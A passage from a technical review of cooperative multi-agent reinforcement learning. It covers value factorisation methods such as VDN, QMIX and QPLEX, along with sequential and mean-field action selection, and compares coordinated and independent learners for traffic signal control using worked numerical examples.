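Even when all agents see everything, a sum of one value per agent may describe the rewards poorly. In the climbing game, the reward is 11 for A,A and 5 for C,C, but a mismatch can give −30. A learner that has tried all nine joint actions equally often could still fit Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) to these rewards by minimising the squared error.

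At the minimum, the errors in each row of the payoff table add up to zero, because otherwise the learner could reduce the total error by shifting that row's value. The same is true of each column. It follows that the fitted value of a joint action is

row average + column average − overall average

The overall average is −31/9, or −3.44. The fit for C,C is therefore 1.67 + 3.67 + 3.44 = 8.78, and the fit for A,A is −6.33 − 6.33 + 3.44 = −9.22. The table shows all nine fitted values, with the true rewards in brackets:

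| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | −9.2 (11) | −10.6 (−30) | 0.8 (0) |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −8.6 (−30) | −9.9 (7) | 1.4 (6) |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −1.2 (0) | −2.6 (0) | 8.8 (5) |

The team picks C,C and earns 5. Training on a shared error has not helped, because each agent still ranks its actions by their average payoff against a partner that plays at random.

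*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) derives the general formula for *n* agents that see the state and collect their data by choosing actions separately. Agent *i*'s value for an action is the average target when it takes that action, minus (n − 1)/n times the overall average. If every joint action earns the same reward, each agent is credited with 1/n of it.

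The averages depend on which joint actions the team has tried. Suppose each agent takes its preferred action but picks at random 5% of the time, and the fit uses only this recent play. A team that already plays A,A then values A at about 10 for each agent and stays there. A team that starts at C,C moves to B,B, where the reward is 7, and stops there without finding A,A. Agent 1 switches first because it values B at 5.4 and C at 4.8. Agent 2 then values B at 6.3 and C at 5.9, so it switches too. This is consistent with the theory. Wang and colleagues prove that with little enough exploration some stable set of additive values gives the optimal policy, but they do not prove that a learner will reach that set from any starting point.

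The fit gives C,C a value of 8.8, but it is worth 5. In a task with many steps, Q-learning would carry such an error into the targets for earlier states. Wang and colleagues construct a task with two agents, two actions and two states where this feedback can make the additive values grow without limit. This happens when the data come from random play and the discount factor is above 0.8. VDN's values also grew without limit in their experiment. With nearly greedy data, the additive values remained stable.

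### Richer ways to combine the values

QMIX, which *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes in full, replaces the sum with a neural network that mixes the individual values. The network must be monotonic, meaning that raising any Qᵢ never lowers the team's value.

∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent *i*

QMIX guarantees IGM by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network, so the joint value never falls when one agent's value rises. Another network computes those weights from the full state, so the mixing can differ from one situation to the next. The agents need neither network once training ends.

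Suppose two robots earn 10 if both lift a crate and nothing otherwise. An additive fit that weights the four combinations of actions equally gives 7.5 when both lift, 2.5 when one does and −2.5 when neither does. QMIX can represent the rewards exactly. If Qᵢ is 1 for lifting and 0 for waiting, the function 10 × max(0, Q₁ + Q₂ − 1) gives the right value in every case and, as QMIX requires, never falls when a Qᵢ rises.

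The climbing game violates the monotonic assumption. If agent 2 plays A, agent 1's best action is A and its worst is B. If agent 2 plays B, the order reverses. A monotonic function has to rank agent 1's actions the same way whatever agent 2 does, so it cannot represent both cases. The matching game violates the assumption for the same reason.

QMIX's extra flexibility may not help much in such games. *QTRAN* (2019) compared methods on 310 two-agent games, with three actions per agent and random payoffs between 0 and 1. VDN and QMIX both missed the best joint action in more than half of the games with non-monotonic payoffs. Their results differed in only 19 games. QMIX did better in 14 of them and VDN in five.

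### Giving the best joint action more weight

A team doesn't need accurate values for every joint action, only the right one at the top. Even an additive function can put A,A first in the climbing game if the fit counts that joint action more heavily. Let A,A have weight *W* and the other eight joint actions weight 1. Solving the least-squares problem gives a fitted value for A,A of

(11W − 27.6)/(W + 0.8)

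With *W* = 1 this is −9.22, as before. Once *W* exceeds about 9.4, both agents prefer action A. With *W* = 10 the fitted value is 7.6, still below the true 11 but higher than any other in the table.

*Weighted QMIX* (2020) applies this idea to monotonic functions. It proves that an idealised version converges to the optimal policy, whereas QMIX with equal weights can miss the best joint action even in simple games. To determine which joint actions deserve more weight, the method trains an additional, unrestricted value function that takes the whole joint action as input. It therefore models joint actions during training, but the agents still act separately.

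QTRAN also learns an unrestricted joint value function. It adds penalties to the training objective that push the individual values to agree with the joint ones, and it found the best joint action in all 310 random games. In StarCraft battles, however, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation* reports poor results, because the exact optimisation takes too much computation and the approximate version is hard to train. Amato points out that QTRAN's proofs show only that the method satisfies the IGM condition, although some researchers took it to cover every value function that does. Amato regards a later method, QPLEX, as more general.

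QPLEX builds the condition into its network structure and can represent every function that meets it. Wang and colleagues prove that such methods converge to the optimal values, as long as the agents' observations reveal the state and the data include every joint action. The second requirement is hard to meet with a large team, but in practice these methods can work well with much less data. On StarCraft data recorded in advance, QPLEX and QTRAN learned well while VDN did poorly.

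*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes QMIX's monotonicity constraint and lets the mixing network learn any function. The agents' individual choices then no longer reliably give the highest team value, so the learning target uses the next joint action the team took. In one two-agent test game, the team earns 12 if both agents choose A, loses 12 if only one does, and otherwise earns nothing. In another, the team earns 12 if both choose A, 10 if either chooses C, and otherwise nothing. With mostly greedy exploration, QMIX settled on a joint action worth 0 in the first game and 10 in the second, while the unconstrained version found the one worth 12 in both.

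Hu and colleagues explain this with a proof that learning moves away from any point where the team's values are right but the individual choices are wrong. The proof does not hold as stated. It models learning as descent on a weighted sum of squared errors, which can never be negative. At such a point all the errors are zero, so the sum is at its minimum and the point cannot be the unstable saddle that the proof describes. The method also did better than QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN in StarCraft and simulated football, but there it had an extra reward for visiting new states, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the constraint.

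### QSIM and inflated targets

*QSIM*, from 2026, repairs a different fault. Q-learning takes the maximum over estimated values, which favours estimates that are too high by chance. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the higher estimate averages 0.5. More options make this worse. If the estimates for all joint actions have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the expected excess is at most

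σ √(2n ln m)

For one agent with five actions this limit is 1.8σ, and for ten such agents it is 5.7σ.

QSIM keeps the mixing network of QMIX, VDN or QPLEX and changes the target:

1. Each agent picks its own best action for the new state, which gives the greedy joint action.
2. The method lists the joint actions in which at most one agent deviates from it. Ten agents with five actions each have 41 of these, counting the greedy one.
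3. A separate network, trained to predict the next observations, measures how similar each deviating action is to the greedy one, with 1 for identical effects. The method ignores actions with a negative similarity.
4. The target uses a weighted average of the listed values instead of the maximum. The weights are proportional to e^(3S), where *S* is the similarity.

Suppose an agent's greedy action has an estimated value of 10, and two alternatives with similarities of 0.5 and 0 have values of 8 and 2. The weights are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, and the weighted average is 9.3.

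QSIM with QMIX had a higher median win rate than QMIX alone on each of eight StarCraft maps. The gain was small on easy maps (99.4% against 97.9% on one) and large on the two hardest, where the rate rose from 38.3% to 75.6% and from 15.0% to 57.1%. The gain was smaller on a version of the benchmark that changes the units and starting positions between episodes.

QSIM does not widen the range of functions that the mixing network can represent. A single-step game has no future value to inflate, so the additive fit to the climbing game still picks C,C. In longer tasks, averaging over deviations can also undervalue states that need precise coordination. If one agent deviates from A,A in the climbing game, the team earns −30 or 0. An equal average over each agent's three options would value reaching that game at −6.3. With QSIM's weights, and assuming similarities of 0, the value would be 8.6,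 still below the 11 that a coordinated team earns.

### Choosing one after another

Agents can keep the full joint structure if each sees what the others have already chosen. By the chain rule of probability, any joint policy is a product of conditional probabilities:

π(**a** | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) · π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) · … · πₙ(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

A factorised policy selects each agent's action without using the actions already selected for other agents. When each choice can depend on the earlier ones, Blue can flip a coin in the corridor and Red can do the opposite, which removes the part of the factorisation gap caused by missing dependence. The Multi-Agent Transformer, which Muning Wen and colleagues introduced in 2022, works this way. It produces the agents' actions one at a time, much as a language model produces words, and uses the same kind of network.

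The team makes *n* choices among *m* options, so ten agents with five actions each compare 50 options in all. The climbing game also becomes easier. Agent 2 sees agent 1's action and can learn that the best reply is to match it. Once agent 2 does this, agent 1 no longer averages over mismatches. Its actions A, B and C are then worth 11, 7 and 5, so it picks A.

The 50 comparisons are only the computation needed to choose the actions. The tenth agent may face any of 1,953,125 combinations of earlier actions, and a table would need to list an action for each. A neural network can cover them only if similar combinations require similar actions, and the team still has to gather enough experience to learn those actions.

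Choosing in sequence also takes time. If each choice takes 10 milliseconds, ten agents need a tenth of a second and a hundred need one second, while agents with separate policies can all choose at once in 10 milliseconds. Every agent must know the order, and each action must reach the agents that choose later. A central computer can run the whole sequence and send the results to the agents. If all agents see the same state and share a random seed, each can also run the whole sequence itself. Otherwise, the team depends on a working channel at every step, and one lost message can disrupt every later choice.

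### Which earlier actions an agent needs to see

An agent can often ignore most of the earlier choices. In *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Tang and Jing (2025) draw an arrow from agent *j* to agent *i* if *i* sees *j*'s action before choosing. They ask which arrows a team needs if its value is a sum over the edges of a coordination graph.

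Ding and colleagues' rule is that agent *i* must see the action of every earlier agent that shares an edge with *i* or with any agent after *i*. They prove that if the policy meets this rule and no agent can improve its reply to any combination of actions it might see, the joint policy is optimal for the team, not merely an equilibrium.

In one of their examples, three agents stand in a line and choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if all play 0 and 1.2 if all play 1. With separate policies, "all play 1" is an equilibrium. If agent 2 sees agent 1 and agent 3 sees agent 2, both can learn to copy, so agent 1 can move the whole team to 0 by switching. Suppose instead that agent 2 chooses last and sees both others, who don't see each other. Agent 2 may learn to play 1 only if they both do. Agent 1 then gains nothing by switching alone, and the team can stay at 1.2. This arrangement breaks the rule,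 which requires agent 3 to see agent 1's action because agent 3 chooses before agent 2, and agent 2 shares an edge with agent 1.

In the square of four agents that illustrated variable elimination, the rule means that agent 2 sees agent 1's action, agent 3 sees the actions of agents 1 and 2, and agent 4 sees those of agents 2 and 3. These are exactly the actions that each agent's best reply depended on in that example. The agents now learn those replies as policies instead of computing them from value tables at every step.

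A chain of ten agents needs nine arrows, compared with 45 when each agent sees all earlier choices. It still takes ten turns if the agents choose from one end to the other. In a star, the central agent can go first and the other nine can follow together, so the team needs two turns. As with elimination, finding the order with the fewest dependencies is NP-complete in general.

The theorem assumes that every agent sees the state and that the graph describes long-term value exactly. The second assumption is stricter than it looks because, even if agents affect only their neighbours' immediate rewards, those effects can spread to distant agents over time.

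Ding and colleagues tested single-step games on stars, rings, trees and meshes. Teams with the required arrows found the best joint action, while teams with separate policies often stopped at a worse equilibrium. The benefit shrank when the assumptions failed. On a simulated grid of nine traffic signals that each saw only local traffic, agents that chose in sequence did only marginally better than agents that chose separately, although they learned faster. On a hard StarCraft map, QMIX improved with a sparse set of arrows but got worse when every agent saw all earlier actions, probably because the larger policies needed more experience.

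### Comparing actions before a simultaneous choice

*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) avoids the waiting time. Its graph has a node for every pair of agent and action, such as "agent 3 waits". Each node starts with the agent's observation and the action. Attention then passes information between all the nodes, and each agent receives a summary of its own nodes. All agents choose simultaneously, each using its own history and this summary. Ten agents with five actions each have 50 nodes and 2,500 ordered pairs of nodes. For n agents with m actions each, the computation therefore grows with n²m².

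In the main test, each of six agents sees a private random number between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds only if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act. The new method succeeded 95.7% of the time, and the alternatives succeeded between 23.2% and 45.0% of the time. Removing the links between different agents' nodes reduced performance to the level of independent learners.

This result is stronger evidence about sharing information than about joint choice. Once every agent knows all six numbers, each can act if its own is among the top two, with no further coordination. The graph supplies the numbers because its nodes contain the agents' observations. An agent that knows only its own number can do little better than act when it exceeds 2/3, which succeeds 32.9% of the time if all six agents do it. Deep coordination graphs succeed 45.0% of the time, which is above that limit, and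 *Action-Graph Policies* attributes their score mostly to chance and training effects. A simpler explanation is that agents using these graphs also exchange information before acting, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

The method also had the highest final reward in six simulated tasks with moving agents, but it had the same advantage there. In one task, a "speaker" knows the target and a "listener" has to reach it. Other methods must learn a code for the target, while the graph passes on the speaker's observation directly.

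The summaries also do not make the agents' random choices depend on each other. Each summary is a fixed function of what the agents have seen, and each agent then chooses separately. If Blue and Red run the same network on identical observations, they can still both go.

### Averaging over the crowd

In a very large team, it may not matter who does what, only how many agents do it. Mean field methods build on this assumption. Carmona and Laurière describe the idea as replacing a large population of weakly interacting agents with one representative agent and the distribution of the population. The agent's value function becomes

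Q(s, aᵢ, μ)

where μ gives the share of the other agents that take each action. For ten agents with five actions, the nine others can be spread over the actions in 715 ways, so an agent needs 3,575 values per state. For a hundred agents there are about 4.4 million ways. That is still a lot, but the number of joint actions has 70 digits. A designer who rounds the shares to the nearest tenth needs only 1,001 distributions for a team of any size.

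Suppose drivers choose between two roads to keep their average travel time as low as possible. The long road always takes 20 minutes. The short one takes 10 + 20x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it. The average time is

x(10 + 20x) + 20(1 − x) = 20 − 10x + 20x²

which is lowest, at 18.75 minutes, when a quarter of the drivers take the short road. Each driver can take it with probability 1/4, without knowing what any other driver does. With 1,000 drivers, the share will usually be within one or two percentage points of the target, and these fluctuations add only 0.004 minutes to the expected average. With four drivers they add 0.94 minutes, which wipes out three quarters of the gain over sending everyone down the long road. Four drivers would do better with the convention that driver 1 takes the short road.

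The method therefore suits many similar agents, each with a small effect on the whole. Independent fluctuations cancel out as the population grows, but a shared disturbance, such as rain that makes many drivers change their plans at once, still changes the distribution unpredictably. Carmona and Laurière stress that common sources of randomness keep even an infinite population correlated, and that the learner has to track the distribution as part of the state.

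The approximation fails when the reward depends on what a single agent does. In the Platonia dilemma, the team succeeds only if exactly one agent sends a telegram. In a large group, a second sender barely changes the distribution of actions but loses the team the whole reward. If each of six agents sends a telegram with probability 1/6, the team succeeds 40% of the time. With n agents each sending with probability 1/n, the success rate falls towards 37% as n grows.

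An average also doesn't show which agent takes which action. Having one agent in ten treat the wounded is a good plan if that agent is the medic, but useless if it is a soldier. Position can matter too, since a robot must avoid the particular neighbour in its path. A designer can divide the population into types, such as medics and soldiers, and track a separate distribution for each, but every added type multiplies the number of combinations. With one agent per type, the distributions specify what each agent does, and there are again mⁿ combinations.

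## Traffic signals: joint action in small networks, communication in large ones

Traffic signals are a practical test of these methods. Each intersection is an agent, and its actions are signal phases. A phase is a set of movements that can have a green light at the same time without conflict, such as all traffic going straight ahead from the north and south. The reward usually depends on how many vehicles are queuing or how long they have waited. Neighbouring intersections affect each other because vehicles leaving one soon arrive at the next. All the results below come from traffic simulators.

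In some studies a signal can pick any phase next. In others it can only keep its current phase or move on to the next one in a fixed cycle. This makes a large difference to the number of joint actions:

| Intersections in a square grid | Joint actions, 4 phases each | Joint actions, keep or switch | Values per state for pairs of neighbours, 4 phases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 64 |
| 9 | 262,144 | 512 | 192 |
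| 100 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2,880 |

A computer that evaluates a million joint actions per second could check every joint action for nine intersections with four phases each in about a quarter of a second. For 20 such intersections it would need about 13 days, and a signal has to decide within seconds. If each signal can only keep or switch its phase, 20 intersections have 1,048,576 joint actions. *Model-based graph reinforcement learning for inductive traffic signal control* (Devailly, Larocque and Charlin, 2022) likewise estimates that a full search for 20 intersections could take more than a million queries to its model at each step.

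A network can also have fewer joint actions than its number of intersections suggests. *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (2026) examines a network of nine signals, seven of which had only one distinct action, while the other two had eight each. The network therefore had 64 joint actions, whereas nine signals with eight actions each would have about 134 million, and the controller checked every feasible one of the 64.

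### Max-plus on up to 15 intersections

Kuyer, Whiteson and colleagues (2008) used max-plus to choose the actions of neighbouring signals jointly in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Urban Traffic Control Using Coordination Graphs*. In max-plus, agents exchange messages about the value of their actions. Kuyer's master's thesis, *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning and Coordination for Urban Traffic Control using Coordination Graphs*, describes the method in detail.

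The method values joint actions only for pairs of neighbouring intersections. For each position on a lane, it estimates how much longer a vehicle there will wait, given the phases at its own intersection and one neighbouring intersection. It then values each pair of phases by summing these estimates over all vehicles at the two intersections. Max-plus uses these values to search for the best joint action for the whole network. Because it runs for at most three rounds, conditions more than three links away cannot affect a signal's choice.

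Kuyer compared max-plus with two methods in which each signal chooses separately. In the first, a signal learns to reduce waiting on its own incoming lanes. In the second, it also receives information about congestion on the roads its vehicles are heading for. The second method is a valuable comparison because it gives signals more information while they still choose separately.

The results depended on how much traffic was local, meaning that it crossed a single intersection and then left the network. When vehicles had random destinations, max-plus did no better than the plain local learner on networks of 3 and 15 intersections. With occasional bursts of traffic on the small network, the local learner did slightly better. In the other five tests, max-plus won by a wide margin. The table gives the share of vehicles standing still at the end, with the number still waiting to enter the network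 in brackets, averaged over ten runs:

| Test | Max-plus | Local learner | Local learner with congestion information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 intersections, no local traffic | 15% (0) | 47% (483) | 34% (303) |
| 4 intersections, no local traffic | 9% (0) | 92% (9,260) | 55% (3,967) |
| 15 intersections, all traffic crossing the network | 22% (0) | 44% (4,097) | 41% (895) |
| 15 intersections, bursts of 2,000 vehicles | 19% (1,370) | 89% (94,263) | 68% (56,718) |
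| 15 intersections, no local traffic | 19% (0) | 81% (9,007) | 86% (9,898) |

Kuyer explains the difference with a full road between two intersections. A green light at the upstream end is useless unless the downstream signal also lets traffic leave that road. The local learner values its own phase without regard to the downstream signal, so it keeps giving green to vehicles that cannot move, and the queue spreads to other roads. A pair of signals that values phases together can learn that the upstream green works only in combination with the downstream one.

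Congestion information helped in four of the five tests, but max-plus performed much better in all five. When all traffic crossed the large network, congestion information cut the number of vehicles waiting outside by 78%, but the share of vehicles standing still barely changed. Kuyer suggests that the extra information may also have slowed learning, because it gives each signal more states to learn.

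These tests are the strongest evidence that joint choice helps traffic signals, but Kuyer designed them to need coordination, with heavy traffic and few local trips. The local learner's results also varied greatly. On three intersections without local traffic, its average waiting time was 351 time steps, with a standard deviation of 366. Traffic probably kept moving in some runs and gridlocked in others.

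### Learning with one neighbour at a time

Max-plus requires the signals to negotiate before every decision. A group at the University of Toronto avoided this with MARLIN, in which each signal learns a separate joint value table with each of its neighbours. As El-Tantawy, Abdulhai and Abdelgawad, in *A Novel Self-Learning Intelligent Traffic Signal Control System for Congested Urban Areas*, describe it, a signal does the following for every neighbour:

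1. It observes its own queues and the neighbour's, which together form a joint state.
2. It counts how often the neighbour has chosen each phase in that joint state, and treats the frequencies as probabilities.
3. It updates the value of the pair of phases that the two signals have just used.
4. It works out the expected value of each of its own phases, given the neighbour's probabilities.

The signal then favours the phase with the highest expected value across all its neighbours. With four phases and four neighbours, it keeps 4 × 16 = 64 values for each combination of joint states. A table covering all five signals would have 1,024 joint actions and far more states. MARLIN therefore estimates values for joint actions only over pairs of neighbouring signals, and unlike max-plus, it does not search for a joint action for the whole network.

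This is the local joint action learner from the section on coordination graphs. It uses the same kind of averaging that failed in the climbing game, but this may do less harm here because the probabilities depend on the traffic. If a neighbour always gives green to its longest queue, an agent that knows the queues can almost certainly predict the neighbour's next phase.

The first test covered five intersections in downtown Toronto. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Integrated Network of Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers (MARLIN-ATSC)*, El-Tantawy and Abdulhai (2012) report 7 to 12% less delay than with independent learners, and 32 to 63% less than with fixed signal timings, across different levels and patterns of traffic.

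The larger test simulated the morning rush hour at 59 intersections, with around 25,000 trips. With four phases each, these would have about 3 × 10³⁵ joint actions. The existing signals were a mixture of fixed timings and systems that respond to traffic, one of which the researchers could only approximate. The table shows the average delay in seconds per vehicle at each intersection:

| Scenario | Existing signals | Independent learners | MARLIN | MARLIN compared with independent learners |
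|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady demand | 35.3 | 25.7 | 22.0 | −14.4% |
| Varying demand | 46.3 | 29.4 | 24.5 | −16.7% |
| Fewer drivers who know other routes | 42.4 | 39.2 | 23.5 | −40.1% |

Independent learning alone produced 72% of the total improvement over the existing signals under steady demand, but only 17% in the last scenario. There, drivers who didn't know other routes stayed on congested roads, parts of the network filled up, and the independent learners failed to find good policies. MARLIN got 22,664 vehicles through, compared with 13,739 for the independent learners. As in Kuyer's tests, coordination helped most when the roads between intersections were full.

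El-Tantawy and colleagues attribute MARLIN's gain over independent learners to the agents' coordination mechanism, but their comparison also changes what the agents observe. Independent learners observe only their own queues, while MARLIN's signals also observe their neighbours' queues. Testing a third group of signals, which observed the neighbours' queues but learned values only for their own phases, would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra information.

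### Reusing what two intersections have learned

Both methods so far learn separate values for each part of the network. Van der Pol and Oliehoek (2016), in *Coordinated Deep Reinforcement Learners for Traffic Light Control*, instead train a neural network on a small problem and reuse it, an approach called transfer planning:

1. Train a joint value function for two neighbouring intersections on their own. With four phases each, it has to value only 16 joint actions.
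2. Use a copy of this function for every similar pair of neighbours in the larger network.
3. Add up the copies to get the value of a joint action for the whole network, and choose one with max-plus.

The method again values joint actions only between neighbouring intersections, although the final choice of actions covers the whole network. A grid of 100 intersections has 180 pairs of neighbours, and all of them can use the same value function if the intersections are alike. The team needs no experience with the large network.

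This saving has two drawbacks. A pair of signals trained alone never learns how to deal with a third signal that sends it traffic or blocks its exit. Adding up the copies also distorts the total. If each copy includes the delay at both of its intersections, the delay at an intersection in the middle of a grid is counted four times and the delay at a corner only twice, so the team gives too much weight to traffic in the centre.

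Earlier coordinated methods such as Kuyer's added up separate values for individual vehicles. *Video Demo* (Van der Pol and Oliehoek, 2016) contrasts that approach with its own, which uses deep Q-learning. A neural network can account for how vehicles affect each other, but training it is less reliable. *Integrating Independent and Centralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Network Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Zha, 2019) cites the 2016 work's warning about unstable training and reports similar oscillations in several of the methods it compares.

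### Searching with a learned model

Devailly and colleagues observe that most learning methods for traffic signals either provide no coordination or only let signals communicate. They attribute this to the rapid growth in the number of joint actions as signals are added, which had limited joint action modelling to small road networks. Their method, MuJAM, estimates the value of joint actions across the whole network. It builds on MuZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan.

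MuJAM works at the level of lanes. A graph network summarises the traffic on every lane and predicts how a joint action will change it, then estimates the reward and the future value for each lane. The sum over all lanes is the value of the joint action. To avoid trying every combination, the method works as follows:

1. For each intersection, a small network gives every permitted phase a probability.
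2. MuJAM draws one phase for each intersection, which gives a candidate joint action.
3. It repeats this for several candidates and uses the model to find the best one.
4. It trains the small network to predict each intersection's part of that best joint action, so later candidates are better.

The search simulates 50 trajectories, each one step deep, and limits the number of different candidates based on the number of joint actions. Six signals that can each keep or switch phase have 64 joint actions, and the limit is about 25 candidates. Twenty signals have over a million joint actions, and the search can try at most 50 of them, so the result depends mainly on how good the small neural network's suggestions are.

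Devailly and colleagues tested whether joint search matters by training MuIM, a version of MuJAM that searches separately for each intersection. On random road networks, typically with two to six intersections, MuIM ended with more total delay than MuJAM under the same rules for changing phases. It still did better than the three methods from outside the MuZero family, including an earlier learning method from the same group. Planning with a model therefore helped even without joint search. However, MuIM also maximises reward at each intersection rather than over the network, so the comparison does not separate the effect of joint search from that of a shared goal.

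MuJAM then controlled 3,971 signals in a simulation of Manhattan without further training. It caused less delay than fixed timings, a simple rule based on moving vehicles, and the earlier learning method. Devailly and colleagues describe it as the first coordinated method with explicit joint action modelling on such a scale. But MuJAM ran without its search in Manhattan. Each signal used information about traffic on nearby lanes and drew its own phase from probabilities that joint action modelling had shaped during training on a few intersections.

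*Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (November 2026) keeps the search but reduces the computation it needs. Its controller uses a learned model to predict how a plan, meaning a sequence of phases for every intersection, would perform across the whole network. Nine intersections with four phases and three steps have about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ such plans. The controller searches for the best sequence at each intersection while holding the other intersections' sequences fixed, so one round needs 9 × 64 = 576 evaluations.

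The result is an equilibrium, but *Learned Network Dynamics* acknowledges that several intersections might still lower the shared cost by changing together. This could happen on Kuyer's full road, because neither signal gains by giving the road a green light unless the other does too.

### What larger networks use

In networks of hundreds of signals, researchers mostly let each signal choose its own phase and give it better information. *CoLight* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses attention to combine messages from neighbouring intersections, so a signal can give more weight to a neighbour that is about to send it heavy traffic. The method does not depend on the order in which neighbours are listed. Wei and colleagues ran it on networks with hundreds of signals and report that it outperformed the leading methods of the time.

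CoLight also has fewer weights to learn because every intersection uses the same network. According to *TinyLight* (2022), which measured the size of several traffic controllers, CoLight's first layer has 1,088 weights in one typical configuration. With separate networks, two hundred intersections would need 217,600 weights for that layer. The shared policy also learns from the experience of every intersection.

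Shared policies can control road networks they were not trained on. *Three Essays on Inductive Graph Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Traffic Signal Control* (Devailly, 2022) describes IG-RL, which represents vehicles, lanes and signals as the nodes of a graph. Messages pass along the graph, and each signal uses the result to estimate the value of its own actions, as in independent Q-learning. The same small set of weights works for any layout, so a policy trained on small artificial road networks could control Manhattan's signals without further training. IG-RL is the earlier learning method that MuJAM outperformed.

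The Toronto group also moved from joint values to messages. In eMARLIN, a successor to MARLIN, the signals no longer keep values for pairs of phases. Instead, each intersection has its own Q-network and sends the output of a hidden layer to its neighbours. Wang, Taitler and colleagues designed it for signals with limited bandwidth and no central computer. In *eMARLIN* (2024), they found that it reduced delay more than other methods and needed little more computation than learning in isolation.

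A different option is to learn joint values in a small network and keep only the separate policies. In QCOMBO, the method of Zhang, Yang and Zha, each light learns values for its own two actions, keep or switch, from its own reward. A central function Q(s, **a**) learns the value of joint actions from a weighted sum of all the rewards. Training penalises any difference between the two:

½ [ Q(s, **a**) − Σ kₙ Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ) ]²

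Here oₙ is what light *n* observes, and kₙ is its weight, which is higher for well-connected intersections. The penalty pulls the lights' own values towards what is good for the network. QCOMBO evaluates the central function only at the joint action that the lights choose separately, and never searches it for the best joint action.

In one test, a main road with 700 vehicles per hour crosses a nearly empty side street and then a busy one. A first light that served only its own intersection would keep the main road green almost all the time and send too much traffic to the second light. QCOMBO's first light learned to stop main-road traffic occasionally. The average queue length after training was 1.1, compared with 29.8 for independent Q-learning and 27.6 for lights that switched every 30 seconds. COMA, which also learns joint values during training, reached 7.7.

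The independent learners failed because the first light's reward did not reflect the queue at the second. The number of joint actions was not the cause, since these two lights have only four between them. Results also varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 23.0 for independent Q-learning.

Zhang and colleagues then took a policy trained on a 2 by 2 grid, with 16 joint actions, and applied it to a 6 by 6 grid, with 69 billion. It performed almost as well as on the small grid, and at times earned more reward than a QCOMBO policy trained on the large grid. This suggests that a team can learn joint values on a small network, where there are few joint actions, and then act separately on a large one. However, the experiment did not transfer policies from other methods to the large grid, so an independent learner's policy might have transferred equally well if its training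 had succeeded.

### Independent learners are hard to beat

Ault and Sharon, in *Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Applied to Multi-intersection Traffic Signal Control*, tested whether general multi-agent methods help on more realistic roads. They ran nine methods, including VDN, QMIX, COMA and MAPPO, on models of streets in Cologne and Ingolstadt, Germany. They also included controllers designed for traffic, such as an independent Q-learner that receives more detailed lane data and learns from local rewards. The benchmark's networks have 3 to 21 signals.

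| Network | Result over ten random seeds |
|---|---|
| Ingolstadt region | Only independent learners found stable policies |
| Cologne region | VDN did about as well as the independent Q-learner designed for traffic; two other centrally trained methods got stuck on poorer policies |
| Cologne corridor | No method beat fixed timings |

QMIX and COMA did not converge on a policy in any of the tasks. Ault and Sharon conclude that independent methods outperform those designed explicitly for coordination, and that coordinated behaviour is hard to learn even for three intersections.

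Three signals with four phases each have only 64 joint actions, so the number of joint actions cannot explain the difficulty here. Part of the explanation may be that Ault and Sharon used default learning parameters, and they suggest that tuning might have made QMIX and COMA work. Distance also mattered. Ingolstadt's signals can be far apart, so they affect each other less and after varying delays, while VDN did well in Cologne, which has fewer signals in a smaller area.

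None of the nine methods chooses a joint action while the signals operate, so the study is evidence against central training with separate execution, at least in its standard form, but provides little evidence about max-plus or joint search. The results are most worrying for the Cologne corridor, where the signals are close together and coordination should have helped most.

A more recent paper, *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2026), found instead that centrally trained MAPPO clearly outperformed IPPO, its independent counterpart. Whether central training helps seems to depend on the network, the settings and the reward.

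### Coordination, information or a shared goal

When coordinated signals outperform independent ones, the gain may come from choosing phases jointly, from having more information about the traffic, or from optimising for the neighbours' delays as well as their own. Most studies change at least two of these at once.

Several results from 2026 suggest that communication helps by supplying missing information. *HALight* (2026) deals with signals that lack data for some of their lanes. Each signal receives messages from directly connected neighbours and weights them by attention, which the paper says is meant to make up for the missing data. The messages reflect the previous time step, so the receiver cannot learn from them which phase a neighbour is choosing now. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Adaptive Traffic Signal Control with Transformers* (2024) had improved eMARLIN by giving each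 signal a better memory of past traffic. It attributes the gain in a test in North York, Toronto, to both handling partial observability and better coordination.

*CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes two changes to independent learning. Each signal gets a fuller description of its own traffic, including vehicles still approaching the queue. Training also uses attention to estimate how the states and actions of neighbouring signals affect the value of a signal's choice. CoordLight had shorter average travel times than other learning methods on three real road networks with up to 196 intersections. Tests that removed parts of the system showed that both changes helped, so some of the improvement came from the fuller description of each signal's own traffic, which involves no coordination.

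With eight phases each, 196 intersections have a number of joint actions with 178 digits. CoordLight's signals still choose separately.

*When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* includes a small experiment in which information alone improves a controller's decision. Two streams of traffic have similar queues, only one can have the green light, and a burst of vehicles is about to join the second. A controller given a forecast of the burst switched the green light to the second stream, which cut the predicted cost by 61.5%. It made the same choice whether it searched all combinations of decisions or changed one decision at a time. The researchers built the case to check that their controller could use a forecast, and it does not test coordination because it has only one intersection.

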